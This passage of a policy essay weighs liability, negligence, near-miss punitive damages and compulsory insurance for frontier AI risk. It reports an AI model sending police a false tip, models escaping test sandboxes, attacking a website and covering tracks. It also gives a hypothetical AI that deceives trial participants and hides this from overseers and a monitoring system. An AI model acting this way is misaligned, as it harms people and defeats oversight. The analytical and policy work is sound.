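A mandate can impose the delay directly. A levy equal to expected harm would also delay release, because the firm would owe $0.8bn if it released the model now and nothing if it waited and the test came back clean. But if the charge stayed at $0.8bn whatever the test showed, the firm would expect only $2.7bn from waiting and would release immediately. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for more caution and for charges that respond to new evidence. It favours mandates mainly where officials cannot revise the levy quickly enough to reflect that evidence.

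Caution can also do irreversible harm. Weitzman observes that emitting greenhouse gases may prove a hugely expensive and permanent mistake, but so might investing massively in clean technology that turns out to be partly unnecessary. With AI, if a delayed model would have helped doctors find a treatment, some patients will die before the treatment arrives.

Some of the money firms spend to comply with a rule is also unrecoverable. *Prices vs. Quantities: The Irrelevance of Irreversibility* (Baldursson and von der Fehr, 2004) models firms that must sink money into pollution equipment without knowing what a tradable permit will cost later. A tax removes that uncertainty, but this favours the tax only slightly. In the simplest model, the tax is better when the slope of marginal damage is below 1 if firms can reverse their investments, or below about 1.02 if they cannot and the interest rate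 is 5%. The shape of the harm curve matters far more. A constant tax is ideal when damage is proportional to emissions, and a fixed quota is ideal when damage grows without bound past a known level.

### The evidence on AI

Nobody has measured a harm curve for dangerous AI capabilities. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the size discussed here, so any data come from the low end of the curve and are of little use for estimating the high end. Weitzman compared two formulas for climate damage that give almost identical losses below 5°C of warming but increasingly different losses above it. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) criticizes economists for having chosen between such formulas largely out of habit, although the choice can change the recommended policy dramatically. Similarly, counting today's AI-assisted frauds would not determine which curve to use for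 engineered epidemics.

The economists in this debate mentioned AI only in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters comparable to climate change. He judged these disasters less pressing than climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. Nordhaus put "robotic enslavement" on a similar list. Neither estimated how the danger from AI would grow as systems became more capable.

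There is a reasonable argument that harm would grow abruptly as models improve. Suppose that an attack has ten stages, that a novice depends on the model for all of them, and that a failure at any stage ruins the attempt. If the model gets each stage right half the time, the attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The success rate rises to 11% if the model is 80% reliable at each stage, 35% if it is 90% reliable, and 90% if it is 99% reliable. Steady progress on the stages would therefore look harmless for a long while and then quickly become dangerous.

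But attackers differ in skill. A trained biologist who needed help with only two stages would already succeed 25% of the time with the weakest of these models, and 64% of the time with the next. If attackers had many levels of skill, each improvement in the models would enable a few more of them, and total harm would rise more gradually than it does for the novice alone. Defences such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders would also change the curve, and they improve over time.

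Tests can measure how reliable a model is at each stage of an attack, and testing successive models would show how fast that reliability is rising. But the jump in harm could occur at a very different point on the scale depending on how many people would attempt an attack or how well the defences would hold, and tests cannot show either.

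## Liability versus regulation: Shavell's comparison

Officials setting a levy or cap on AI risk must estimate harm before a release, whereas a court can measure it afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, contrasts this difference with Weitzman's problem, in which officials could misjudge a pollution tax as easily as a pollution limit. Liability can fail, however, because the responsible party may never be sued or may not have the money to pay.

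### Four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is better. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than officials do, because liability lets those parties decide which precautions to take. The case for regulation is stronger when they could not pay for the harm in full, or when they might escape a lawsuit. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because inspectors have to check even people who will never have an accident, while courts act only after one happens.

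Shavell's example of a risk that suits liability is a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits his neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that particular tree, the man can probably pay for a garage, and it is clear who felled the tree. Liability suits dams, nuclear plants and asbestos less well, because the losses can exceed the owner's assets and some of the illnesses appear years later with no obvious source. A frontier AI developer, like the man with the tree, knows its own activity better than officials do, but like the owner of a dam, it could do far more damage than it could pay for.

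### The model

In Shavell's model, a firm under strict liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) and *h* are again the probability of an accident and the harm, *q* is now the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the firm's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two aims coincide only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

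The regulator in Shavell's model knows how harm varies across firms but not how much harm each firm poses, so it sets one standard for all. The best standard is the level of care suited to a firm posing the average harm. It is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of firm. An accident would do $100bn of harm at one kind and $1,900bn at the other. A firm that spends *x* billion dollars on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*) = 0.1*e*^(−*x*). With no care, the chance of an accident is 10%, and each $1bn spent on care cuts it by about 63%. If an accident would do *h* billion dollars of harm, the best level of care is ln(0.1*h*) billion dollars.

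| Rule | Care, safer firm | Care, dangerous firm | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | $2.30bn | $5.25bn | $4.77bn |
| Liability, unlimited assets, certain suit | $2.30bn | $5.25bn | $4.77bn |
| Liability, unlimited assets, 50% chance of suit | $1.61bn | $4.55bn | $5.08bn |
| Best uniform standard | $4.61bn | $4.61bn | $5.61bn |
| Liability, assets of $100bn, certain suit | $2.30bn | $2.30bn | $12.30bn |
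| Liability, assets of $100bn, 50% chance of suit | $1.61bn | $1.61bn | $21.61bn |

Under liability, each firm can lose only its $100bn of assets, so it acts as if an accident would do $100bn of harm. That is correct for the safer firm, but it leaves the dangerous one with a 1% chance of a $1,900bn accident, an expected harm of $19bn. The uniform standard leads to much smaller errors. Compared with the first-best, it wastes $1.40bn on the safer firm and loses $0.26bn on the dangerous one.

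The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability less here than limited assets do. A 50% chance of suit halves both firms' expected payments, whereas a $100bn limit on assets cuts the dangerous firm's by about 95% and leaves the safer firm's unchanged. If a lawsuit is certain, liability outperforms the standard once each firm has about $468bn in assets. If assets are unlimited, it does so once the chance of suit exceeds about 35%.

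The comparison is generous to the regulator because it assumes the regulator knows the average harm, $1,000bn. If the regulator thought the average was $100bn, it would set the standard at $2.30bn, and the average social cost would be the same as under liability with assets of $100bn. Overestimating the average as $10,000bn would do less damage. The regulator would then set the standard at $6.91bn, and the average social cost would be $7.01bn.

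In Shavell's numerical example, harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability outperforms the best regulatory standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, and even when they have $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard does better when those figures fall to $60,000 and 50%. The firms in this example could pay for most of the accidents they might cause, which is hardly true of a company whose model might help start an epidemic. Shavell also finds that using both instruments together is often better than using either alone.

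### What a developer can pay

Economists call a party judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. The firm in the running example is judgment-proof because it has $100bn of assets and a model that could do $800bn of harm. Without safeguards, it has a 1% chance of losing everything, so its expected payment is $1bn. Safeguards would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected payment to $0.1bn. They cost $1bn and save the firm only $0.9bn, so it does not install them, although they would reduce the expected harm to other people by $7.2bn.

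The firm can lose no more than its $100bn, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not change its decision. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer with less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1tn of damage and the other a 1% risk of $5tn. If the second is more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the first.

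Ramakrishnan puts the leading AI companies' and their cloud partners' combined spending on the next generation of systems at hundreds of billions of dollars. But victims cannot claim money that a company has already spent on electricity and rented chips, and Ramzanali's tax survey reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable. Much of such a company's value lies in the profits investors expect from future models, and a catastrophe caused by one of its models could destroy most of that value long before a court reached a judgment. A developer owned by a large, profitable technology company has more resources behind it, although courts do not automatically make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Ramakrishnan expects that some forms of misuse would bankrupt even the richest developers.

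A developer may also become more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a firm that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is awaiting judgment. The firm expects to lose everything, so it has little to fear from causing further harm, and a risky new model might earn enough to save it. If it is competing to build more capable AI, its best chance of survival might be to develop that AI faster.

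Liability still deters smaller harms. A company with $100bn has a strong incentive to avoid a $5bn accident if the victims can find out who caused it.

### Who knows more about the risk

Developers know far more than officials about how their models behave. Ramakrishnan cites an estimate that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, and notes that many of the leading independent testing organisations rely on former employees of the large laboratories. These organisations also need the laboratories' permission to examine their models. On Shavell's reasoning, this gap in knowledge is the strongest argument for liability, because a regulator that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones will impose the same precautions on both.

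But the harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could defend itself. An intelligence agency probably knows more than an AI company about potential attackers, and a public health agency about society's defenses. Shavell makes a similar point about environmental and medical risks, where a regulator's specialists may understand the danger better than the firm does. In an extension of the model, regulation is better if the regulator knows that the harm is much greater than firms believe.

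Liability can also discourage a developer from using its advantage in discovering risks, because investigating a danger creates documents that may later help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Careful testing can also help a company defend itself in court, so liability can encourage testing too. Still, Shavell's model assumes that firms know the harm they might do, so it is not a good fit for a firm that would rather not know.

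### Tracing harm to a model

If the firm in the running example could pay any sum, the safeguards would save it $7.2bn times the chance of being sued, so it would install them if that chance was above about 14%. A firm with $200bn of assets would install them only if the chance was above about 56%, because a lawsuit could cost it at most a quarter of the harm.

How a developer releases a model affects the chance that victims can sue it successfully. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log what they do. If it publishes the model for download, victims of a cyberattack may struggle to show which model the attacker used. Suppose the chance of a successful suit is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, and the developer can pay any damages in full. If it kept the model on its servers and the expected harm was $8bn, it would owe $7.2bn on average.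 If publishing the model doubled the expected harm to $16bn, it would owe only $1.6bn on average. The need to prove causation can therefore give developers a financial reason to choose the riskier form of release, as Ramakrishnan notes.

The theft of about $6.3bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had several causes, including an AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned whom the engineer worked with. In September, they offered a colleague a job at a fake company and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used that colleague's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.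 They emptied the wallets nine days later.

The obstacle to liability in this case is that the thieves are almost beyond the reach of a civil court. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), and North Korea denied it. The theft was noticed, and Binance was able to pay. It promised to cover all customer losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October.

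That would leave anyone seeking compensation to look for a defendant with money. If another company had supplied the model behind the AI tool, Binance would have to show that the attackers could not have reached the wallets without the tool. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have found another way in. To prove negligence, Binance would also have to show that a more careful developer would have prevented the misuse, even though the commands may have seemed to come from an authorised employee. Binance decided what the tool could reach in its network. If the model's developer had to pay regardless of fault, its customers would have less reason to restrict such tools, unless courts reduced the damages awarded to careless victims.

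The Binance theft is therefore poor evidence that liability would make AI developers more careful, but better evidence that it can have that effect on businesses that use AI, since Binance bore the loss and could have prevented it.

### Harm that only the developer can see

The other case involved almost no damage, but it shows how long an AI system's actions can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false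 homicide tip"*.

The police had the tip in their records the whole time but had no reason to connect it with an AI company. A lawsuit was possible only because the developer investigated and disclosed what it found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a similar search, which found incidents of Claude models reaching the open internet during tests. In one incident, a model attacked a real company's website across four separate runs. Outsiders could not have done that search, because only Anthropic had the transcripts.

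Shavell's *q* for such harms depends partly on the potential defendant's honesty. Suppose victims would notice 10% of these harms themselves, and a developer that monitors its models would find and disclose the rest. If each incident does $10m of harm, monitoring raises the developer's expected payment per incident from $1m to $10m. Liability alone would then give the developer a reason not to monitor, unless monitoring also helped it prevent later incidents or a court would punish it for failing to monitor.

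The police also had little to sue for, because a spam filter stopped the tip before they could act on it. Acting on it might have wasted investigators' time or led them to question an innocent person. A regulator can act on a near miss like this, but a developer pays damages only for harm that occurs, so a dangerous habit that has not yet caused harm costs it nothing in court.

The four internet incidents also raise the question of who should pay. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A victim might blame Anthropic, the partner or both, and each could blame the other.

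Catastrophes would usually be easier to detect than these incidents, though not necessarily easier to trace. An epidemic would be obvious, but it might begin months after the attacker last used a model, and investigators might never find the attacker's computer.

### The cost of courts and inspectors

Shavell illustrates the administrative advantage of liability with the numerical example described earlier. The chance of an accident in that example is about 0.0003, and Shavell supposes that each accident costs $200 to settle or litigate. The expected administrative cost is therefore about six cents per firm, less than the price of almost any inspection, though random checks would narrow the gap.

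For frontier AI the advantage is much smaller and may be reversed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator has few places to inspect, while lawsuits over a catastrophe would be very expensive. If lawyers and experts consumed a tenth of the $100bn that the firm in the running example could pay, the expected cost of litigation would be $100m without safeguards and $10m with them. A $10m inspection would cost no more than the lower figure. For the many businesses that only use AI, inspecting each one could easily cost more than the occasional lawsuit.

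### Strict liability or negligence

The calculations so far have assumed strict liability, under which taking care only makes an accident less likely. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell says in a footnote that negligence would leave the model's results essentially unaltered, except that firms with enough assets and a high enough chance of being sued would take first-best care even if they could not pay in full. In the two-firm example, the dangerous firm needs $1,900bn in assets to take full care under strict liability but only about $699bn under negligence.

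The difference is small in the running example. Reasonable care would save the firm its whole expected payment of $1bn, which equals the cost of the safeguards, so the firm would be indifferent to installing them. It would need slightly more than $100bn to prefer installing them, compared with about $111bn under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason, using the example of a developer that has $5bn and might cause $200bn of harm. The table adds the costs that follow from these figures, assuming a lawsuit is certain.

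| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total under strict liability | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to choose one of the others. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because $50m is less than $60m. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, the developer will prefer to spend $10m, act negligently and risk bankruptcy. A demanding standard of care would therefore achieve less than a moderate one, unless something else made the developer comply.

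Strict liability works better than negligence in guiding a firm's decision whether to release a model at all. Suppose the model in the running example would earn only $1.5bn, and that the firm could pay for any harm. Releasing it with safeguards would cost society $1.8bn, made up of $1bn for the safeguards and $0.8bn in remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm would bear both costs and lose $0.3bn, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay only for the safeguards and make $0.5bn, so it would release the model.

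Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with a danger that no known precaution would prevent, because a court cannot name anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself unreasonable, as a Pennsylvania court did when it said that drug companies breach their duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. This answer is convincing for a model that is obviously too dangerous, but less so for the $1.5bn model, since a jury would have to notice that the costs exceeded the benefits by only $0.3bn.

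The same example supports a negligence rule if users would gain $3bn beyond what they pay. Releasing the model would then benefit society by $2.7bn, but strict liability would still prevent it, because the developer would bear all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI, whose uses include teaching and medical diagnosis. Weil and Shavell would subsidise such benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse questions whose answers might lead to a lawsuit, such as questions about safe doses of a medicine.

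Negligence is harder for victims to prove. They need evidence of what happened inside the company and experts who can explain it, and many of those experts have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan suggests that a jury should be allowed to infer negligence without further proof when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime for a person. In the case of the false police tip, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model's instructions forbade several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions." A plaintiff could argue that adding a line to forbid them would have cost almost nothing. Under strict liability the plaintiff would not need that argument, and the public might learn less about the company's precautions.

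A compromise would apply strict liability only to unusually dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and negligence to everything else. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to draw the line, because the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, including guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them, so legislation would probably be necessary. The objection about lost benefits is weaker here, because few users need help designing a pathogen. But strict liability does least to encourage care where developers are least able to pay for the harm, as with an engineered epidemic.

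## Making liability reach harms that no firm can pay for

A court cannot collect $800bn in damages from a firm that has $100bn, but it could charge the firm for the risk of a disaster that large when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Weil proposes doing this with punitive damages, which courts add to compensation for the victims' losses. Another approach is to require developers to buy insurance before they release a system, so that an insurer with more money at stake has a reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

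### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10m.

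The accident also reveals that the developer released a system that deceives people when honest methods fail. It did limited damage this time, but the developer probably could not have known beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected harm was

0.002 × $1,000bn = $2bn

and the court adds that sum to the award, so each victim receives $20m on top of the $100,000. The extra money has nothing to do with the victims' injuries. It charges the developer, while the developer can still pay, for a risk it imposed on everybody.

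### How often a smaller accident comes first

An extra $2bn is the right amount only if every release this dangerous leads to a lawsuit over a smaller accident. If some don't, their developers avoid the extra damages, so the awards against the others must be larger. If the chance of such a lawsuit is *s*, the extra damages must be $2bn/*s*.

| Chance of a lawsuit over a smaller accident | Extra damages needed | Extra damages per victim | Expected extra payment by a firm with $100bn |
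|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2bn | $20m | $2bn |
| 1 in 10 | $20bn | $200m | $2bn |
| 1 in 50 | $100bn | $1bn | $2bn |
| 1 in 100 | $200bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000bn | $20bn | $0.1bn |

Once the chance falls below about one in 50, the firm is judgment-proof again and expects to pay less than the risk it created.

The extra damages may still change the firm's decision. In the running example, the safeguards cost $1bn and are worth $0.9bn to the firm because they make it less likely to lose its own $100bn in a catastrophe. It therefore needs only slightly more than $0.1bn of further incentive to install them. If the safeguards also make smaller accidents ten times less likely, and any such accident would bankrupt the firm, it will install them when the chance of a smaller accident without them is above about one in 900.

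If the safeguards prevent catastrophes but not smaller accidents, that chance has to be above about one in 110. The jury must also notice the safeguards and reduce the award to match, because an award that was the same either way would give the firm no additional reason to install them.

Warnings of some kind have been common in 2026. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a Senate hearing's discussion of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. But a court can add extra damages only if somebody is able to bring a case. After the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for instance, a jury would have had no award to increase.

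### What the extra damages would miss

Weil acknowledges that the proposal works badly if smaller accidents seldom precede larger ones, since developers and their insurers could then safely ignore the extra damages. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, but there is at least some reason. Weil suggests that the clinical trial system may have failed in a limited way because it had a short time horizon or a poor grasp of its situation. Developers are working hard to remove both weaknesses, and a system without them might do far more harm without a smaller accident first.

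A second limit that Weil mentions is that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a lawsuit in the clinical trial example is one in ten, so the extra damages are $20bn. The developer could spend $100m on halving the number of small accidents without changing the risk of catastrophe. It would save $1bn in expected extra damages, but the public would gain only $0.5m from the injuries avoided. A jury could remove this saving by doubling the extra damages to $40bn, but it would have to estimate the chance of the small accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

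Developers would not be liable for some harms they contribute to. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to approach the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable, so Weil thinks openly published models may need direct regulation. Courts also might be unable to reach a developer that moves abroad or whose laboratory is taken over by a government. Weil would like the United States and China to enforce each other's judgments by treaty but doubts that this is practical. A developer may also be unable to keep out another country's intelligence service, even if it is liable for the results of a security breach, so Weil would accept some rules and government help with security.

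American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. It has long required malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that plaintiffs won't be able to prove either in most AI cases. Courts also hesitate to allow punitive damages that are a high multiple of the compensation, because of concerns about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The extra damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation, and they would have to be 2,000 times if only one such release in ten led to a lawsuit.

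Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter, a purpose that does not depend on malice. State courts or a legislature could change the rule. Legislation would resolve the malice requirement, but it might not resolve the due process concern, which comes from the Constitution.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

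Weil made the proposal in reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give lawsuits an important but secondary role. They would probably prefer regulation by an agency if forced to choose, and they see tort law as a stopgap until an adequate agency exists and a support for it afterwards. Weil would make liability the centrepiece and use other instruments where it falls short.

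One objection from van der Merwe and colleagues is that a company can pay only what it has, which is the problem near-miss damages are supposed to solve. But they add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Judges may well be even more reluctant to make a company pay for a huge disaster that didn't happen.

They also think tort law may develop too slowly. A case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before a court can make new law. Weil agrees that this is a serious concern and would have legislatures write the rules in advance. Developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, so a clear statute could affect their behaviour before anyone sued.

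Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that juries may lack the technical knowledge to judge a developer's precautions. Weil answers that strict liability does not require them to. This is a good answer for ordinary damages but a weaker one for near-miss damages, because the jury must put a number on a catastrophe that has not happened, and each side's expert will offer a different number.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage projects whose benefits to the public exceed their risks. Weil thinks regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same reduction in risk, because officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer that must pay for the remaining risk has a reason to look for new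 precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues largely accept this last point. They add that negligence liability can push companies to do more than regulations require, since courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

Two of their arguments favour lawsuits. A company can lobby one agency more easily than many courts in different states, and a court can judge each case on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. Weil concedes that tort law cannot handle election interference or political disinformation, where nobody suffers a concrete injury.

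The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, because they have different versions of tort law in mind. Van der Merwe and colleagues mostly assess the law that American courts already apply, which has the great advantage of needing no new legislation. Weil's version lacks that advantage because it needs new laws on strict liability, punitive damages and insurance, so it has to be judged against whatever else a legislature could pass. The strongest point in its favour is that it rewards firms for taking precautions nobody has thought of yet, but it depends heavily on smaller accidents happening first and giving somebody grounds to sue.

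### Higher damages for every ordinary accident

A simpler rule would make developers pay more than the actual harm after any ordinary accident, without asking a jury how bad things might have been. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies this kind of rule for partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In its model, the AI can injure third parties in ordinary accidents and may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical.

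They find that raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can stop firms from giving the AI too much autonomy. Doing so can make society better off even if it reduces research spending. A well-designed rule can produce both the right amount of autonomy and balanced research when the research lowers the AI's risks in general, but no such rule is fully efficient when the research targets only the extreme risk.

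The kind of research matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of an ordinary accident that does $1bn of harm and a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that does $1tn. The total expected harm is $2.1bn. If the developer must pay $21bn for an ordinary accident, its expected payment is also $2.1bn.

| Research that halves | Benefit to society | Saving in the developer's damages |
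|---|---|---|
| Both risks | $1.05bn | $1.05bn |
| Only the risk of catastrophe | $1bn | zero |

The developer gains as much as society does from the general research. But it gains almost nothing from the research aimed at catastrophe, because that research doesn't make the accidents the developer pays for less likely. It only lowers the developer's chance of losing its own assets.

A jury applying Weil's formula could in principle correct this. If it found that the research had halved the risk of catastrophe, it would award $11bn instead of $21bn, and the developer would expect to save $1bn. A fixed multiple gives developers little reason to work on preventing catastrophes in particular, which is the case for asking a jury to estimate the catastrophic risk despite the difficulties.

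### A premium as a private levy

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay before any accident happens. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers could release a model only if they found an affordable policy or their investors put up enough capital instead. The insurer would also assess the risk more cautiously than an optimistic developer might.

A premium that equals the expected loss and depends on the developer's precautions works like the ideal levy, except that a private company sets it. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the law caps the developer's liability at the amount of cover, that victims always sue, and that the insurer adds nothing for costs or profit.

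| Insurance | Charge or expected loss without safeguards | Charge or expected loss with safeguards | Firm's gain without | Firm's gain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | $0.1bn | $4bn | $3.9bn |
| $800bn of cover | $8bn | $0.8bn | −$3bn | $3.2bn |
| $200bn of cover | $2bn | $0.2bn | $3bn | $3.8bn |
| $200bn of cover, flat premium | $2bn | $2bn | $3bn | $2bn |

The firm would never buy full cover voluntarily, because it would have to pay $8bn to avoid a loss it values at $1bn. This is the main reason to make the insurance compulsory.

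Cover above about $111bn is enough to make the safeguards worth buying, even if a catastrophe would cause greater losses, provided the premium reflects the safeguards. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm has installed them and charges $2bn either way, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. The firm gains $0.1bn by leaving the safeguards out when it is uninsured, but $1bn with the flat premium, because the insurer then bears the loss.

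Insurers also charge only for what they expect to pay. Weil points out that some catastrophes would be so disruptive that the legal system would stop working, and a sensible insurer would charge nothing to cover a claim that no court could enforce. Near-miss damages would bring part of that risk back into the premium, because the insurer would have to pay them while the courts still functioned. Insurance would in turn make larger near-miss awards collectable. With $200bn of cover, victims could recover the full award in the one-in-100 row of the earlier table.

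### When insurers reduce risk

Whether insurers make their customers safer in practice has long been disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects evidence on both sides. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability.

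Trout argues that insurance lowers harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that the policy creates. This condition is easier to meet when the firm would take far too little care without insurance, for example because it is judgment-proof, racing competitors or overconfident. Trout sees the most potential for insurance to reduce harm in catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the firm's customers. Firms already have some market incentive to protect customers, who avoid products that hurt them, but much less to protect other people.

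Frontier AI has most of these problems, so Trout sees a large potential benefit, but not one that the market would deliver by itself. Standard policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so Trout proposes a narrow mandate covering only catastrophes. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with a captive, an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the developer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the question, although the company did not fund the research.

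A government might encourage a monopoly insurer because it would have no need to cut its prices to win business and could pay for safety research without helping a rival. The plan's weakness is that five AI developers are a very small pool. A motor insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing in the same year, whereas a single AI catastrophe could exhaust a mutual's funds. A mutual with $200bn would also be judgment-proof against any larger claim.

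Van der Merwe and colleagues think insurance for damages beyond a developer's own assets could reduce the problem of very large accidents, but they warn that insurers usually insist on a cap and might be unable to insure such uncertain risks at all. They also note that the public record does not show whether frontier developers have liability insurance, or how much.

### The nuclear precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes treating frontier AI much as American law treats nuclear power, which insurers have covered for decades. A developer would be strictly liable for any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, so that several companies would not each have to insure against the same event. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay alone and require it to buy insurance.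 The government would deal with losses that private insurers could not cover.

Every developer's liability is already capped in practice, because it cannot pay more than its assets. Trout argues that a higher cap with compulsory insurance is stricter than unlimited liability without insurance. This holds in the running example, where the firm leaves out the safeguards if it has no insurance but installs them if it has $200bn of cover.

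Nuclear insurers also monitor plant safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's only provider of third-party cover, regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. A separate mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. This is an impressive result, but it depended partly on the regulator. American nuclear plants have had a powerful licensing agency for most of this period, so their safety record does not show what insurers would achieve without one.

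Weil argues that the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability, besides protecting the industry, is a poor model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and regulators can write rules that require it, so people still have some protection when damages are capped. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, because no set of rules could replace that incentive.

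Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200bn would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to make them do less. In some cases they should do less. The model in the earlier example would earn only $1.5bn, while its safeguards and the remaining expected harm together cost $1.8bn. With $200bn of cover, its developer pays $1bn for the safeguards and $0.2bn for insurance, so it releases the model and makes $0.3bn, at a loss to society of $0.3bn. With $800bn of cover, it would not release the model. So a cap can be high enough to get the safeguards installed but too low to stop the release of models that should stay off the market. But insurers might be able to cover Trout's cap, while nobody has shown that they could cover $800bn.

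### The American liability bills

Liability gained support in Washington in the autumn of 2026, partly as an alternative to regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks considered existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws might be too weak, and few precedents show who should pay for the acts of an AI agent or how careful its developer must be.

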